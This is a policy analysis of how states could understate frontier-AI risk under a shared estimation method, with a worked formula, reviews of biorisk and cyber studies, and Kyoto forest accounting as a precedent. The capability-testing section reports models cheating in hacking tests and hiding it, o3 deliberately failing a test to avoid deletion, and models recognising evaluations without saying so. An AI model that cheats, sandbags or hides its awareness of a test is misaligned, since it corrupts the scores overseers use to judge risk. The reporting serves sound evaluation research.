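# How states could understate their own AI risk under a shared estimation method, and what review would deter it

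## A shared method for estimating AI risk, and why a state might report low

Governments are discussing whether to estimate the catastrophic risk of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) by a common method, meaning an agreed procedure that every participating state would apply to the same risk. The catastrophes under discussion include biological and cyber attacks aided by a model, and the loss of human control over AI systems. A state could follow the procedure exactly and still report a misleadingly low figure, because any workable procedure leaves some choices to the people who apply it. A state games the method when it makes those choices so that the result misleads in its favour. No binding common method for AI exists as of December 2026, so no state has had one to game. The nearest evidence comes from older schemes for forest carbon, emission credits, diesel exhaust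 and budget deficits, where governments or their agencies supplied or approved figures they had a stake in.

### What is on the table in late 2026

On 9 November 2026, governments, AI companies and research groups signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They give particular attention to misuse in cyber operations and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to models that act with growing autonomy or against their developers' intentions. They also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, risk assessments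 and stress-test results.

The Dutch government lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six, without Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Those three probably signed later, since the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six, with a note that the statement "remains open to new endorsements". The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also pointed out that the signatories set no shared limit on acceptable risk. The word "verification" appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch text and in the French presidency's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*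 (2026), but not in the Canadian text.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants an arrangement open to every country. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he called on member states to develop a framework for AI risk management, with independent oversight, within a year (AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he asked the Security Council for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). The heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had made similar requests to the Council on 23 September. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Amodei asked for evaluation systems that states could use to assess frontier models and verify commitments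 (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes both speeches).

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in September, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing practices need not lead the two governments to produce comparable risk estimates.

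### What the method would contain, and who would apply it

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies concerned with AI testing, published an early official outline of a shared method in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The network proposed estimating risk against criteria such as tolerance levels or thresholds, with example scenarios that would reach them. It wanted the estimates to be based on evidence, falsifiable, and documented well enough for independent evaluators to repeat the work.

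A method along these lines would start from a scenario, such as a small group with little training trying to make a pathogen with a model's help. Officials would then gather data, including results of tests on the model, records of past attacks and expert judgements. The data would not settle every quantity, and the method would need a number, called a parameter, for each one left open. These parameters would include how many groups would try, how often the developer's safeguards would stop them, and the uplift, which is the rise in an attacker's chance of success from using the model. The state would use the parameters and the data to calculate a result, perhaps a yearly probability of catastrophe, and compare it with the level that the participants have agreed to tolerate. A result above that level would call for action.

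States would probably do this work themselves. The Paris signatories refer to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, and to compliance overseen by those authorities, though they also include credible, independent evaluation by third parties. The institutes' 2024 statement lets each member adapt its assessments to domestic frameworks. Governments outside the Paris group are even more wary of handing the task to anyone else. At the September Council meeting, the Russian delegate said that states should decide on AI controls at the national level (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, in Chinese). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).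 China has its own national scheme. On 14 September, its authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of risks (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*).

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University described a detailed form of national self-assessment in 2025, in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The panel is a UN body that reviews existing research on AI each year and does none of its own. Under this arrangement, a national body such as an AI institute or a ministry would collect the data and analyse them according to UN guidance. The UN would compile the national reports into a global picture and could send follow-up questions. She notes that the World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way,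 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization also use national self-assessments.

National bodies know their own laws and circumstances, and leaving the assessments to them saves the UN money. Fournier-Tombs also considers having the UN, or an observatory that supports the panel, assess each country directly, but she warns that UN-run national assessments take many resources and close coordination with national agencies. Assessors of frontier AI would also need access to models and test results that companies guard closely. A government can demand that access from a company on its territory, but a UN observatory cannot. She expects the panel to begin with a single global assessment and add national ones over time.

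She acknowledges that the quality of self-reporting would vary between countries, that differences in how governments apply the method would make the combined data unreliable, and that some reports would arrive late or incomplete. She attributes the late and incomplete reports to bureaucratic inefficiency and low priority. She does not discuss deliberate understatement, which is a different problem because more money and better training for the national bodies would not fix it and might even make the understatement more skilful.

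### Why a state might want a low figure

A state has reason to avoid reporting a high figure. If a result above the tolerable level creates pressure to delay a release, restrict a model or pay for safeguards, the burden falls on companies that the government may badly want to succeed. Guterres told the Council on 24 November that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry are driving an uncontrolled race in AI. President Donald Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress was no reason to pause. A government with such goals can still report honestly, but reporting a high figure would go against its own interest.

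States that don't lead the field can also be tempted to report low. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) observed that much of the world may worry more about failing to benefit from AI than about its dangers. It included low-income countries in this group, as well as China and France, which wanted to grow their own AI industries. France has since hosted the Paris declaration, so such positions can shift, or at least coexist with a public commitment to safety.

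Military advantage also mostly gives states a reason to report low. Rivals can learn from an accurate estimate what a state could do with a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and the estimate invites limits on a capability that the armed forces would like to keep. However, a government focused on deterrence might prefer its rivals to think its systems are formidable. Prestige is another reason to report low, and in this field it also affects sales. The US administration wants American AI to become the global benchmark, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. No government with that ambition would welcome an official table that ranked its companies' models among the most dangerous in the world.

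Every government also has a reason to want an accurate estimate, since a catastrophe may well begin at home. This protects against low reporting less than it seems to, because a government can keep a candid estimate for its own use and send a lower one abroad. A state is more likely to do this if it expects its rivals to report low, since it will then see its own candour as a handicap. Guterres raised a related fear in September when he warned of a race to the bottom on AI safety and said that voluntary pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

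States have the opposite incentive when the estimate concerns a rival. A high estimate of another country's risk can justify export controls, or support a demand for limits that would bind the rival's companies more tightly than one's own. Under self-reporting, a state would not write its rival's estimate, but it could challenge that estimate in review, publish a competing one, or press for rules that suit it while the method is being negotiated. For example, a government whose companies keep their models' weights secret might argue for parameters that make freely downloadable models look especially dangerous. A competitor's accusation of understatement therefore deserves a hearing but also some distrust, because the accuser has a stake too.

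### Four moves within the rules

A state that wants a lower figure can get one in four ways without breaking the method.

*Input selection* is the choice of which data, tests or expert judgements enter the estimate. A state might submit a round of tests in which the evaluators gave the model few tools and little time, and leave out a more thorough round. *Parameter choice* is the setting of a number that the method leaves to the reporting state. Officials might assume, for example, that hardly any group in the world would attempt a biological attack. A *favourable reference level* is a projected or historical figure that makes the effect of a state's AI look small when the method compares it with the actual result. A state that projects a great deal of cybercrime for a world without advanced AI can then attribute very little of the actual total to its models. A *narrow reporting boundary*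 reduces what a state must count, for instance by excluding military systems.

The reference level, which is easy to confuse with the tolerable level, is the amount of risk that would exist anyway, and each state might well project its own. The tolerable level is the most risk that participants would jointly agree to accept. The reference level matters only if the method counts added risk rather than total risk, which is one reason negotiators should care about the choice between the two, even though it sounds technical.

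The Paris text already leaves states room to choose the boundary of what they report. Its signatories promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings but do not define the term. Some such exception is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen would also help an attacker. But the same exception could cover a finding that is merely embarrassing, and a reader who sees only the published part cannot tell how much is missing. An exemption for military systems would also be hard to contain. Guterres told the Council that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring. A single model may write code for both a bank and a cyber command, so whoever classifies it as civilian or military decides whether it counts.

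### Gaming, honest disagreement and false reporting

A low figure alone does not show that a state has gamed the method, because honest disagreement, gaming and false reporting can all produce identical reports. Suppose the method asks each state how many groups are likely to attempt a biological attack. One state gives a low number because its analysts read the history of terrorism that way. Other analysts read it differently, and this is honest disagreement. A second state exploits the method by giving the same number because it is the lowest that reviewers will accept, which is gaming. A third state gives that number and says it knows of no other groups, although its intelligence service has identified several more. This is false reporting, which breaks the method because the state is giving data it knows to be untrue.

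Outsiders can seldom tell gaming from honest disagreement, because the difference lies in the reasons behind a choice, which they rarely see. Even insiders may not see those reasons clearly, since officials who spend months looking for a defensible low number can come to believe in it. An estimate can also fall without any single state manipulating it. Pouget and colleagues point out that political interests can dilute findings when policymakers help to draft them, especially when the task is to assign likelihoods to future scenarios. They note that critics have accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

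There is more reason for such doubts with AI than with climate. The same authors argue that AI's impacts are harder to measure and predict, and that much of the best data belongs to companies whose commercial interests could influence what they share. Experience will also be slow to correct the estimates, because catastrophes are rare and several years without one would fit a low estimate and a fairly high one about equally well.

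The line between gaming and false reporting is clearer, but where it falls depends on how the method is worded. If the method requires a state to submit every test it has run and certify that the list is complete, a state that hides a bad result has lied. If it requires only "representative" tests, the same omission may be legal input selection. Tighter wording therefore turns some gaming into a violation, which is easier to condemn but not always easier to detect.

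An honest analyst who faces ten uncertain choices will usually make some that raise the figure, so outsiders have reason to question a report in which all ten lower it. That pattern does not prove bad faith, because a single sincere belief, say that terrorists are mostly incompetent, can push many of the ten in the same direction. The institutes' demand for reproducible assessments would help with invented test results and arithmetic errors, but much less with one-sided choices. A reviewer who starts from the state's attacker count and choice of tests will arrive at the state's answer, so proposals for verification have to cover those inputs as well as the calculation.

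## How an AI risk estimate can be understated within the rules

Imagine a country whose officials have to estimate how many AI-assisted catastrophes to expect in a year. The country and all of its numbers are fictional. The common method gives the officials a formula with four inputs:

expected catastrophes per year = N × a × u × (1 − m)

N is the number of groups that want to cause a catastrophe, and a is the share of them that make an attempt in a given year. The uplift, u, is how much an AI model adds to an attempt's chance of success. Safeguards on the model block that help in a share m of attempts, so it gets through in the remaining 1 − m.

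Suppose a neutral panel assessing a country would estimate that there are 50 groups, that one in ten makes an attempt each year, that the uplift is 0.004, and that safeguards work half the time. Five attempts a year, times 0.004, times 0.5, gives 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, or one a century. The participating states have agreed to tolerate no more than 0.001 a year, so the country's risk is ten times the limit. Its officials then pick a more favourable value for each input.

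| Input | Neutral value | Favourable value | Result falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, groups with intent | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| a, share attempting in a year | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| u, uplift | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 |
| m, share blocked by safeguards | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.01 | 0.0006 | about 17 |

No single change alters the estimate by more than a factor of 2.5, but the factors multiply, and the estimate drops to 0.0006, well below the limit. The officials needed all four changes to get below it. The largest, to the safeguards, would have lowered the estimate only to 0.004 by itself, and any three together would have left it at 0.001 or higher.

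The formula also covers only the systems the country chooses to count. If the officials leave out military systems, and these carry as much risk as the civilian ones, the true figure is 0.02, about 33 times the reported one.

Officials can lower u by choosing a favourable reference level, because uplift is the difference between an attempt's chance of success with AI and its chance without it. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time with AI and 1% of the time without it, which gives the neutral uplift of 0.004. If officials instead assume that attackers would succeed 1.2% of the time without AI, the uplift halves to 0.002, even though the evidence about the AI is unchanged.

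### What a reviewer could notice

A reviewer who checks the four numbers one at a time will probably accept each of them, since neither thirty nor fifty groups is an absurd count, but the combination is harder to accept. Suppose an honest team would give a number at least this favourable on any one input a quarter of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it does so on all four is ¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 256. The reviewer could test the one-in-four assumption by putting the same questions to outside experts and checking whether the state's answers fall in the most favourable quarter of theirs.

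But the errors are probably not independent. The same analysts set all four numbers, often from the same intelligence reports, and a single belief about terrorists' competence can lower N, a and u together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) allow for this in their simulations of AI-assisted cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They expect one person's estimates to be correlated, so for each simulated outcome they take every input, such as the attacker count and the success rate, from a single expert.

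Even moderate correlation between inputs makes four favourable values much more likely. Suppose a quarter of honest teams are optimists, who pick a favourable value 70% of the time, and the rest do so 10% of the time. Each input still has a 1 in 4 chance of being favourable, but the chance that all four are favourable rises to about 1 in 17. If one belief determined all four, the chance would be 1 in 4.

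The figure of 1 in 256 is the probability that an honest state's report would show the suspicious pattern by accident, not the probability that the state is honest. If 25 honest states each filed a fresh report every year for ten years, a reviewer should expect about one of those reports to show the pattern. A state that knew of the test could also avoid it by leaving N at the neutral 50 and raising m slightly further, to 0.81. It would then report 0.00095, which is still under the limit, with only three inputs that look favourable. Honest teams with independent errors would produce three or more such inputs in about one report in 20.

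### How far published estimates move

Published estimates leave more room for understatement than the fictional one. The most similar is Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organisation GovAI. Righetti multiplies six parameters, from the number of people with various levels of training to the number of deaths, to estimate the risk that a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Without advanced AI, the yearly chance is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. If nobody adds safeguards, the chance rises to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

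The top of that second range is about 85 times the bottom, a much larger gap than the 17-fold one in the example. The bottom equals the central estimate without AI, so a state could compare the low end of a good-faith estimate with that central figure and report that AI adds no risk.

Much of the uncertainty is about how many trained biologists would want to do such a thing, which corresponds to N and a in the example. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a year, and that the rate is lower for everyone else. There are few cases to check this estimate against. Righetti also doubles the rate for science and engineering graduates in the AI scenario, reasoning that more people will try if they know that AI improves their chances. The formula in the example leaves out this effect unless the officials raise the value of a.

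Some inputs are hard to check because the reasoning behind them is secret. Righetti assumes that about 20% of releases would grow into an epidemic, based largely on private conversations with experts. Righetti leaves out much of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, but offers further details to some decision-makers on request. A government with no good basis for its figure might withhold its reasoning in the same way a responsible government would.

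Outside reviewers came fairly close to Righetti's results. The median estimates of six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, though Righetti's report, which they were reviewing, may have influenced their answers. In a separate survey of 46 experts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical capabilities. The surveys differ in what they count and what they assume about AI, so the levels are not strictly comparable. Still, the risk rises five- to sevenfold in all three sets of estimates, while the starting points differ by a factor of three. A reviewer may find it easier to judge whether a state's estimate of the relative increase is plausible than whether its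 estimate of the absolute level is.

Murray, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, and colleagues found that estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, they compared nine human experts with simulated experts, which were instances of an AI model prompted to play various specialists. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A state that used simulated experts to save money, as a method might well permit, could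 get most of the 17-fold reduction in the example without choosing any parameters itself.

Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so a reviewer has no single most important input to check thoroughly. They also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. In two of the nine scenarios, current AI appeared to lower the risk. They attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and gave ranges that were too narrow. A state could still select those two scenarios and cite serious research to support them.

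Modellers choose which scenarios to include before they calculate anything. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) recommend combining types of attacker, target and method, then modelling the most relevant combinations, since no one can model them all. They note that cyber estimates can at least be checked later against yearly loss figures. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and those figures don't change, the modellers know that something is wrong. For biological attacks, they write, the absence of recent cases sets only an upper bound.

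Negotiators could respond by setting a stricter limit than they need. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) observes that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, and calls for thresholds with margins of safety. A tenfold margin would put the working limit in the example at 0.0001, and the favourable estimate of 0.0006 would fail. An honest country with a true risk of 0.0005 would also fail, which would give it a reason to bias its own inputs.

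### Uplift and the novice trial

The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they brought 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a Massachusetts laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

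The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been above one. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. In an analysis devised after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

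A state could take its uplift from any of these figures. We can see the effect on the example by keeping the neutral values for the other inputs, again assuming that an attempt without AI succeeds 1% of the time, and applying the trial's ratios to that chance.

| Figure taken from the trial | Ratio | Implied u | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result for the core tasks | 0.79 | −0.0021 | no increase |
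| Pooled estimate for a typical task | 1.42 | 0.0042 | 0.0105 |
| Upper bound | 2.62 | 0.0162 | 0.0405 |

If the state uses the observed result, its other inputs don't matter, because anything multiplied by an uplift of zero is zero. It would be quoting the trial's pre-registered main outcome, which scientists usually trust more than an analysis devised later. But it would also be relying on a difference of one person. Far fewer participants succeeded than the researchers had expected, and they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using the upper bound isn't neutral either. It suits a method designed to err on the side of caution, but such a method should require every state to use it.

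A state could also exploit the trial's age. Participants used models from mid-2025, but a state assessing a model released in late 2026 could still truthfully cite it as the largest trial of its kind. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. They also tested tasks separately and supplied the materials, so a ratio measured in their laboratory may not hold for a whole attack.

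In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts about this last step. When respondents imagined a future trial in which AI multiplied novices' success by five, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak only roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. A state could cite this as a reason to scale down any uplift measured in a laboratory, and it might be right to do so.

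Most of the same respondents had predicted far more success in the novice trial than there was. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%. Experts can therefore overestimate risk, and a state that replaces their judgement with a lower measured figure is not necessarily gaming the estimate.

Their forecasts also show that the definition of uplift can change which experts give the lower estimate. The median virologist expected success to rise from 30% to 40% with AI, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) expected a rise from 8% to 16%. The superforecasters' estimate of uplift is lower in percentage points, but the virologists' is lower as a ratio. A state that knew the definition in advance could invite whichever group it expected to give the lower estimate.

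### What capability tests reveal

Trials with human participants take months, so officials would often infer uplift from tests of the model alone. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to bring out what the model can do. It also depends on how long testers let the model work, which they usually limit by setting a budget in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about 8% of the tasks in one of its hacking test suites were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped before ten million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

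AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. It is therefore hard to say when an honest tester should stop, because the next doubling will probably reveal a little more but cost twice as much. The institute has warned that cheaper tests can lead governments to underestimate capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A state could still defend a low budget by citing the cost, or by arguing that a small criminal group would not pay for 50 million tokens per task either. The second argument has some merit for petty crime but very little for well-funded attackers.

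Testers also have to decide how to score a model that cheats, for instance by finding the answer online or attacking the software that grades it. This choice can affect the result more than anything else. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon was about 11 hours under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure. It was 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

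A state that wanted a low figure would pick the 11 hours and could point out that it was following METR's standard practice. The practice is sensible, since a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might still be able to do it, so 11 hours is closer to a floor than to a best guess. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, and relied partly on other test scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

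Cheating is common enough that every state would face this decision. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI had an AI monitor read the full record of models' reasoning and actions in hacking tests, where a model has to find a hidden code without leaving the permitted target or breaking the stated rules. The researchers checked the monitor against examples of cheating they found by hand, and they treat its counts as a minimum. Every model they tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently do it more or less often. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many had not mentioned it in their written reasoning.

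Successful cheating affects a score more than attempts do, and it can be rare. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's past test records and found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. They regard these figures as lower bounds too.

In the benchmark with the highest cheating rate, models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but instead crashed the server by flooding it. Hamin and Edelman count this as cheating because the test was meant to measure whether models could exploit the flaw. It is less clear whether a national risk estimate should exclude such runs, since attackers also crash servers. Officials could remove them on the grounds of good measurement, and the estimate would then omit a real, if crude, capability.

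Models can also lower their own scores. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing set. Because the experimenters supplied the motive, the result does not show how often models do this in ordinary tests. But models often recognize tests. O'Brien cites AISI results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its suspicion of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

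If a model holds back in tests, the state gets a low score without having done anything to cause it. Its officials could check for this by making the tests more realistic or examining the model's internal workings, or they could just record the score. Most methods would probably allow either. If the officials had no particular reason to suspect the model, an outsider could hardly call it dishonest to skip the check, so a government that prefers a low figure has an incentive not to look.

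### Which attackers the safeguards stop

The value of m seems easier to measure, because testers can send a model dangerous requests and count the refusals, but the count depends on the testers' skill. The AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other for some kinds of request. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested. A state would get a high m by testing with casual users and a low one by hiring specialists, perhaps close to zero if the specialists had enough time.

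The formula uses the share of attempts that safeguards block, and unless the method defined "attempt", a state could also choose whether to count single requests or whole campaigns. Suppose a safeguard blocks 80% of individual requests, and an attacker who fails tries again in another way. If the tries are independent, the safeguard stops an attacker who makes up to three tries only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The favourable value of 0.8 and the neutral value of 0.5 could thus describe the same safeguard.

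### Whether national-security pressure lowers the bar

The tolerable level has so far stayed fixed at 0.001. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that security competition will weaken such limits too. They say AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety use talk of an arms race with China to justify lower standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet. In established safety engineering, a system has to meet a set risk threshold in a defined use. They object that general tests of a model's capabilities are replacing this approach, even for military systems. They cite a US Defense Department task force that used capability testing and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite a speech in which Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

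Rivalry alone evidently does not prevent a country from adopting explicit risk limits, and the history that Khlaaf and Myers West recount is therefore evidence against the simplest version of their argument. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods for setting nuclear risk limits during the arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, equal to the everyday risks that people normally accept. Khlaaf and Myers West attribute the difference between nuclear power and AI to who sets the limits. Elected representatives and regulators helped to set the nuclear limits, whereas people with an interest in deploying AI are now setting their own. That explanation is plausible, but it narrows the claim to cases in which interested parties control the threshold. Starr's bound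 also applied to power stations, so it is not evidence of how strictly the government treated its nuclear weapons programme, which is the closer parallel to military AI.

The evidence for a decline is thin as well. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that no government or international body had agreed AI risk thresholds when they wrote. They therefore could not compare a limit before and after the pressure began, and instead compare AI practice with the standards of other industries. This shows that AI faces looser rules, but the novelty of the technology could explain much of that. Not all safety-focused researchers want to discard the older approach, either. SaferAI's researchers take nuclear power and aviation as their models and want regulators to set limits in terms of expected harm.

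Under a common method, states would agree on the limit together, so no single government could loosen it quietly. The pressure that Khlaaf and Myers West describe would then more likely affect the inputs and the reporting boundary. Their argument is stronger here, because companies keep the details of their models confidential and armed forces classify how they use them, leaving outsiders little to examine.

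## Kyoto Protocol forest accounting, 2001 to 2020

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty under the UN climate convention, set binding limits on developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions, first for 2008–2012 and then for 2013–2020. Countries could meet part of their obligation with the carbon dioxide that their forests absorbed. For the second period, each country proposed the reference level for its own forests, and a country that projected a small uptake could easily exceed it. The proposals, the reviews and the later harvest figures are public, so outsiders can examine far more here than they can with AI.

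### Why forests are hard to count

A country's forest sink, the net amount of carbon dioxide its forests absorb, can change even when forest management does not. By contrast, a coal-fired power station that runs the same way every year emits about the same amount every year. Trees absorb carbon at a rate that depends on their age, and older forests generally grow more slowly. Age also affects harvests. If foresters always fell a certain species at 80 years, the amount they cut in any decade depends on how many trees reach 80 in that decade, which planting and storms determined long before. *Science-based approach for credible accounting of mitigation in managed forests* (Grassi, Pilli and colleagues, 2018) uses this harvest example to explain why the sink can change under constant management.

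The cycles can be longer than a treaty period. *Understanding Land Use in the UNFCCC* (Iversen, Lee and Rocha, 2014) points out that foresters in New Zealand planted most of the older commercial stands within a few years of each other, so the trees also mature together. Fires add large swings. In 2003, wildfires in Australia burned more than 4.5 million hectares, three times the area burned in the next most severe fire year since 1990. Trees also grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide or when nitrogen pollution fertilizes the soil. In 2001, governments asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for a practical way to separate such effects from deliberate management. An IPCC meeting concluded in 2003 that scientists could not yet provide one.

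Negotiators therefore treated reporting and accounting as separate steps. In reporting, a country estimates how much carbon dioxide its managed forests absorbed or released that year. Under IPCC guidance, everything that happens on managed land counts as the result of human activity. In accounting, the country compares that estimate with a benchmark. If the result is better than the benchmark, the country earns credits it can use to cover emissions from cars or factories. If the result is worse, it receives debits that it has to make up elsewhere.

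The choice of benchmark can affect a country's forest accounting more than anything that happens in the forest. Suppose a country's forests absorbed 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and now absorb 30 million tonnes a year because the trees have aged.

| Accounting rule | Benchmark | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross-net | Zero | Credit of 30 million tonnes |
| Gross-net with a 15% cap | Zero, but only 15% of the sink counts | Credit of 4.5 million tonnes |
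| Net-net | The 1990 sink of 40 million tonnes | Debit of 10 million tonnes |
| Projected reference level | A projected sink of 15 million tonnes | Credit of 15 million tonnes |

The country reports a sink of 30 million tonnes in every row. The net-net rule penalizes it for having old trees, and the uncapped gross-net rule credits it for growth that would have happened anyway. Critics call these credits windfalls. Over two decades, the Kyoto countries used versions of all these rules for forests or other land.

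### Two late insertions in 1997

The 1997 treaty's rules on land use, land-use change and forestry (LULUCF) required countries to count deforestation and the planting of new forests since 1990. Countries could choose whether to count four other activities: managing existing forests, managing cropland, managing grazing land, and revegetation. According to *LULUCF in the post-2012 regime* (Macintosh 2011), Japan inserted this choice at the last minute. A country could then count the activities it expected to earn credits and leave out those it expected to produce debits.

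Countries appear to have chosen according to what they stood to gain. In a group of 21 developed countries, 13 chose to count forest management in the first period. Ten of the eleven with the most to gain, judged mainly by their forest cover and the credits they could claim per hectare, did so. Only three of the other ten did, although those ten included the United States, which never ratified the protocol. Macintosh adds that the definition of forest management was ambiguous enough for a country to include forests that absorbed carbon and exclude those that released it. A military exemption could create a similarly narrow reporting boundary in an AI estimate.

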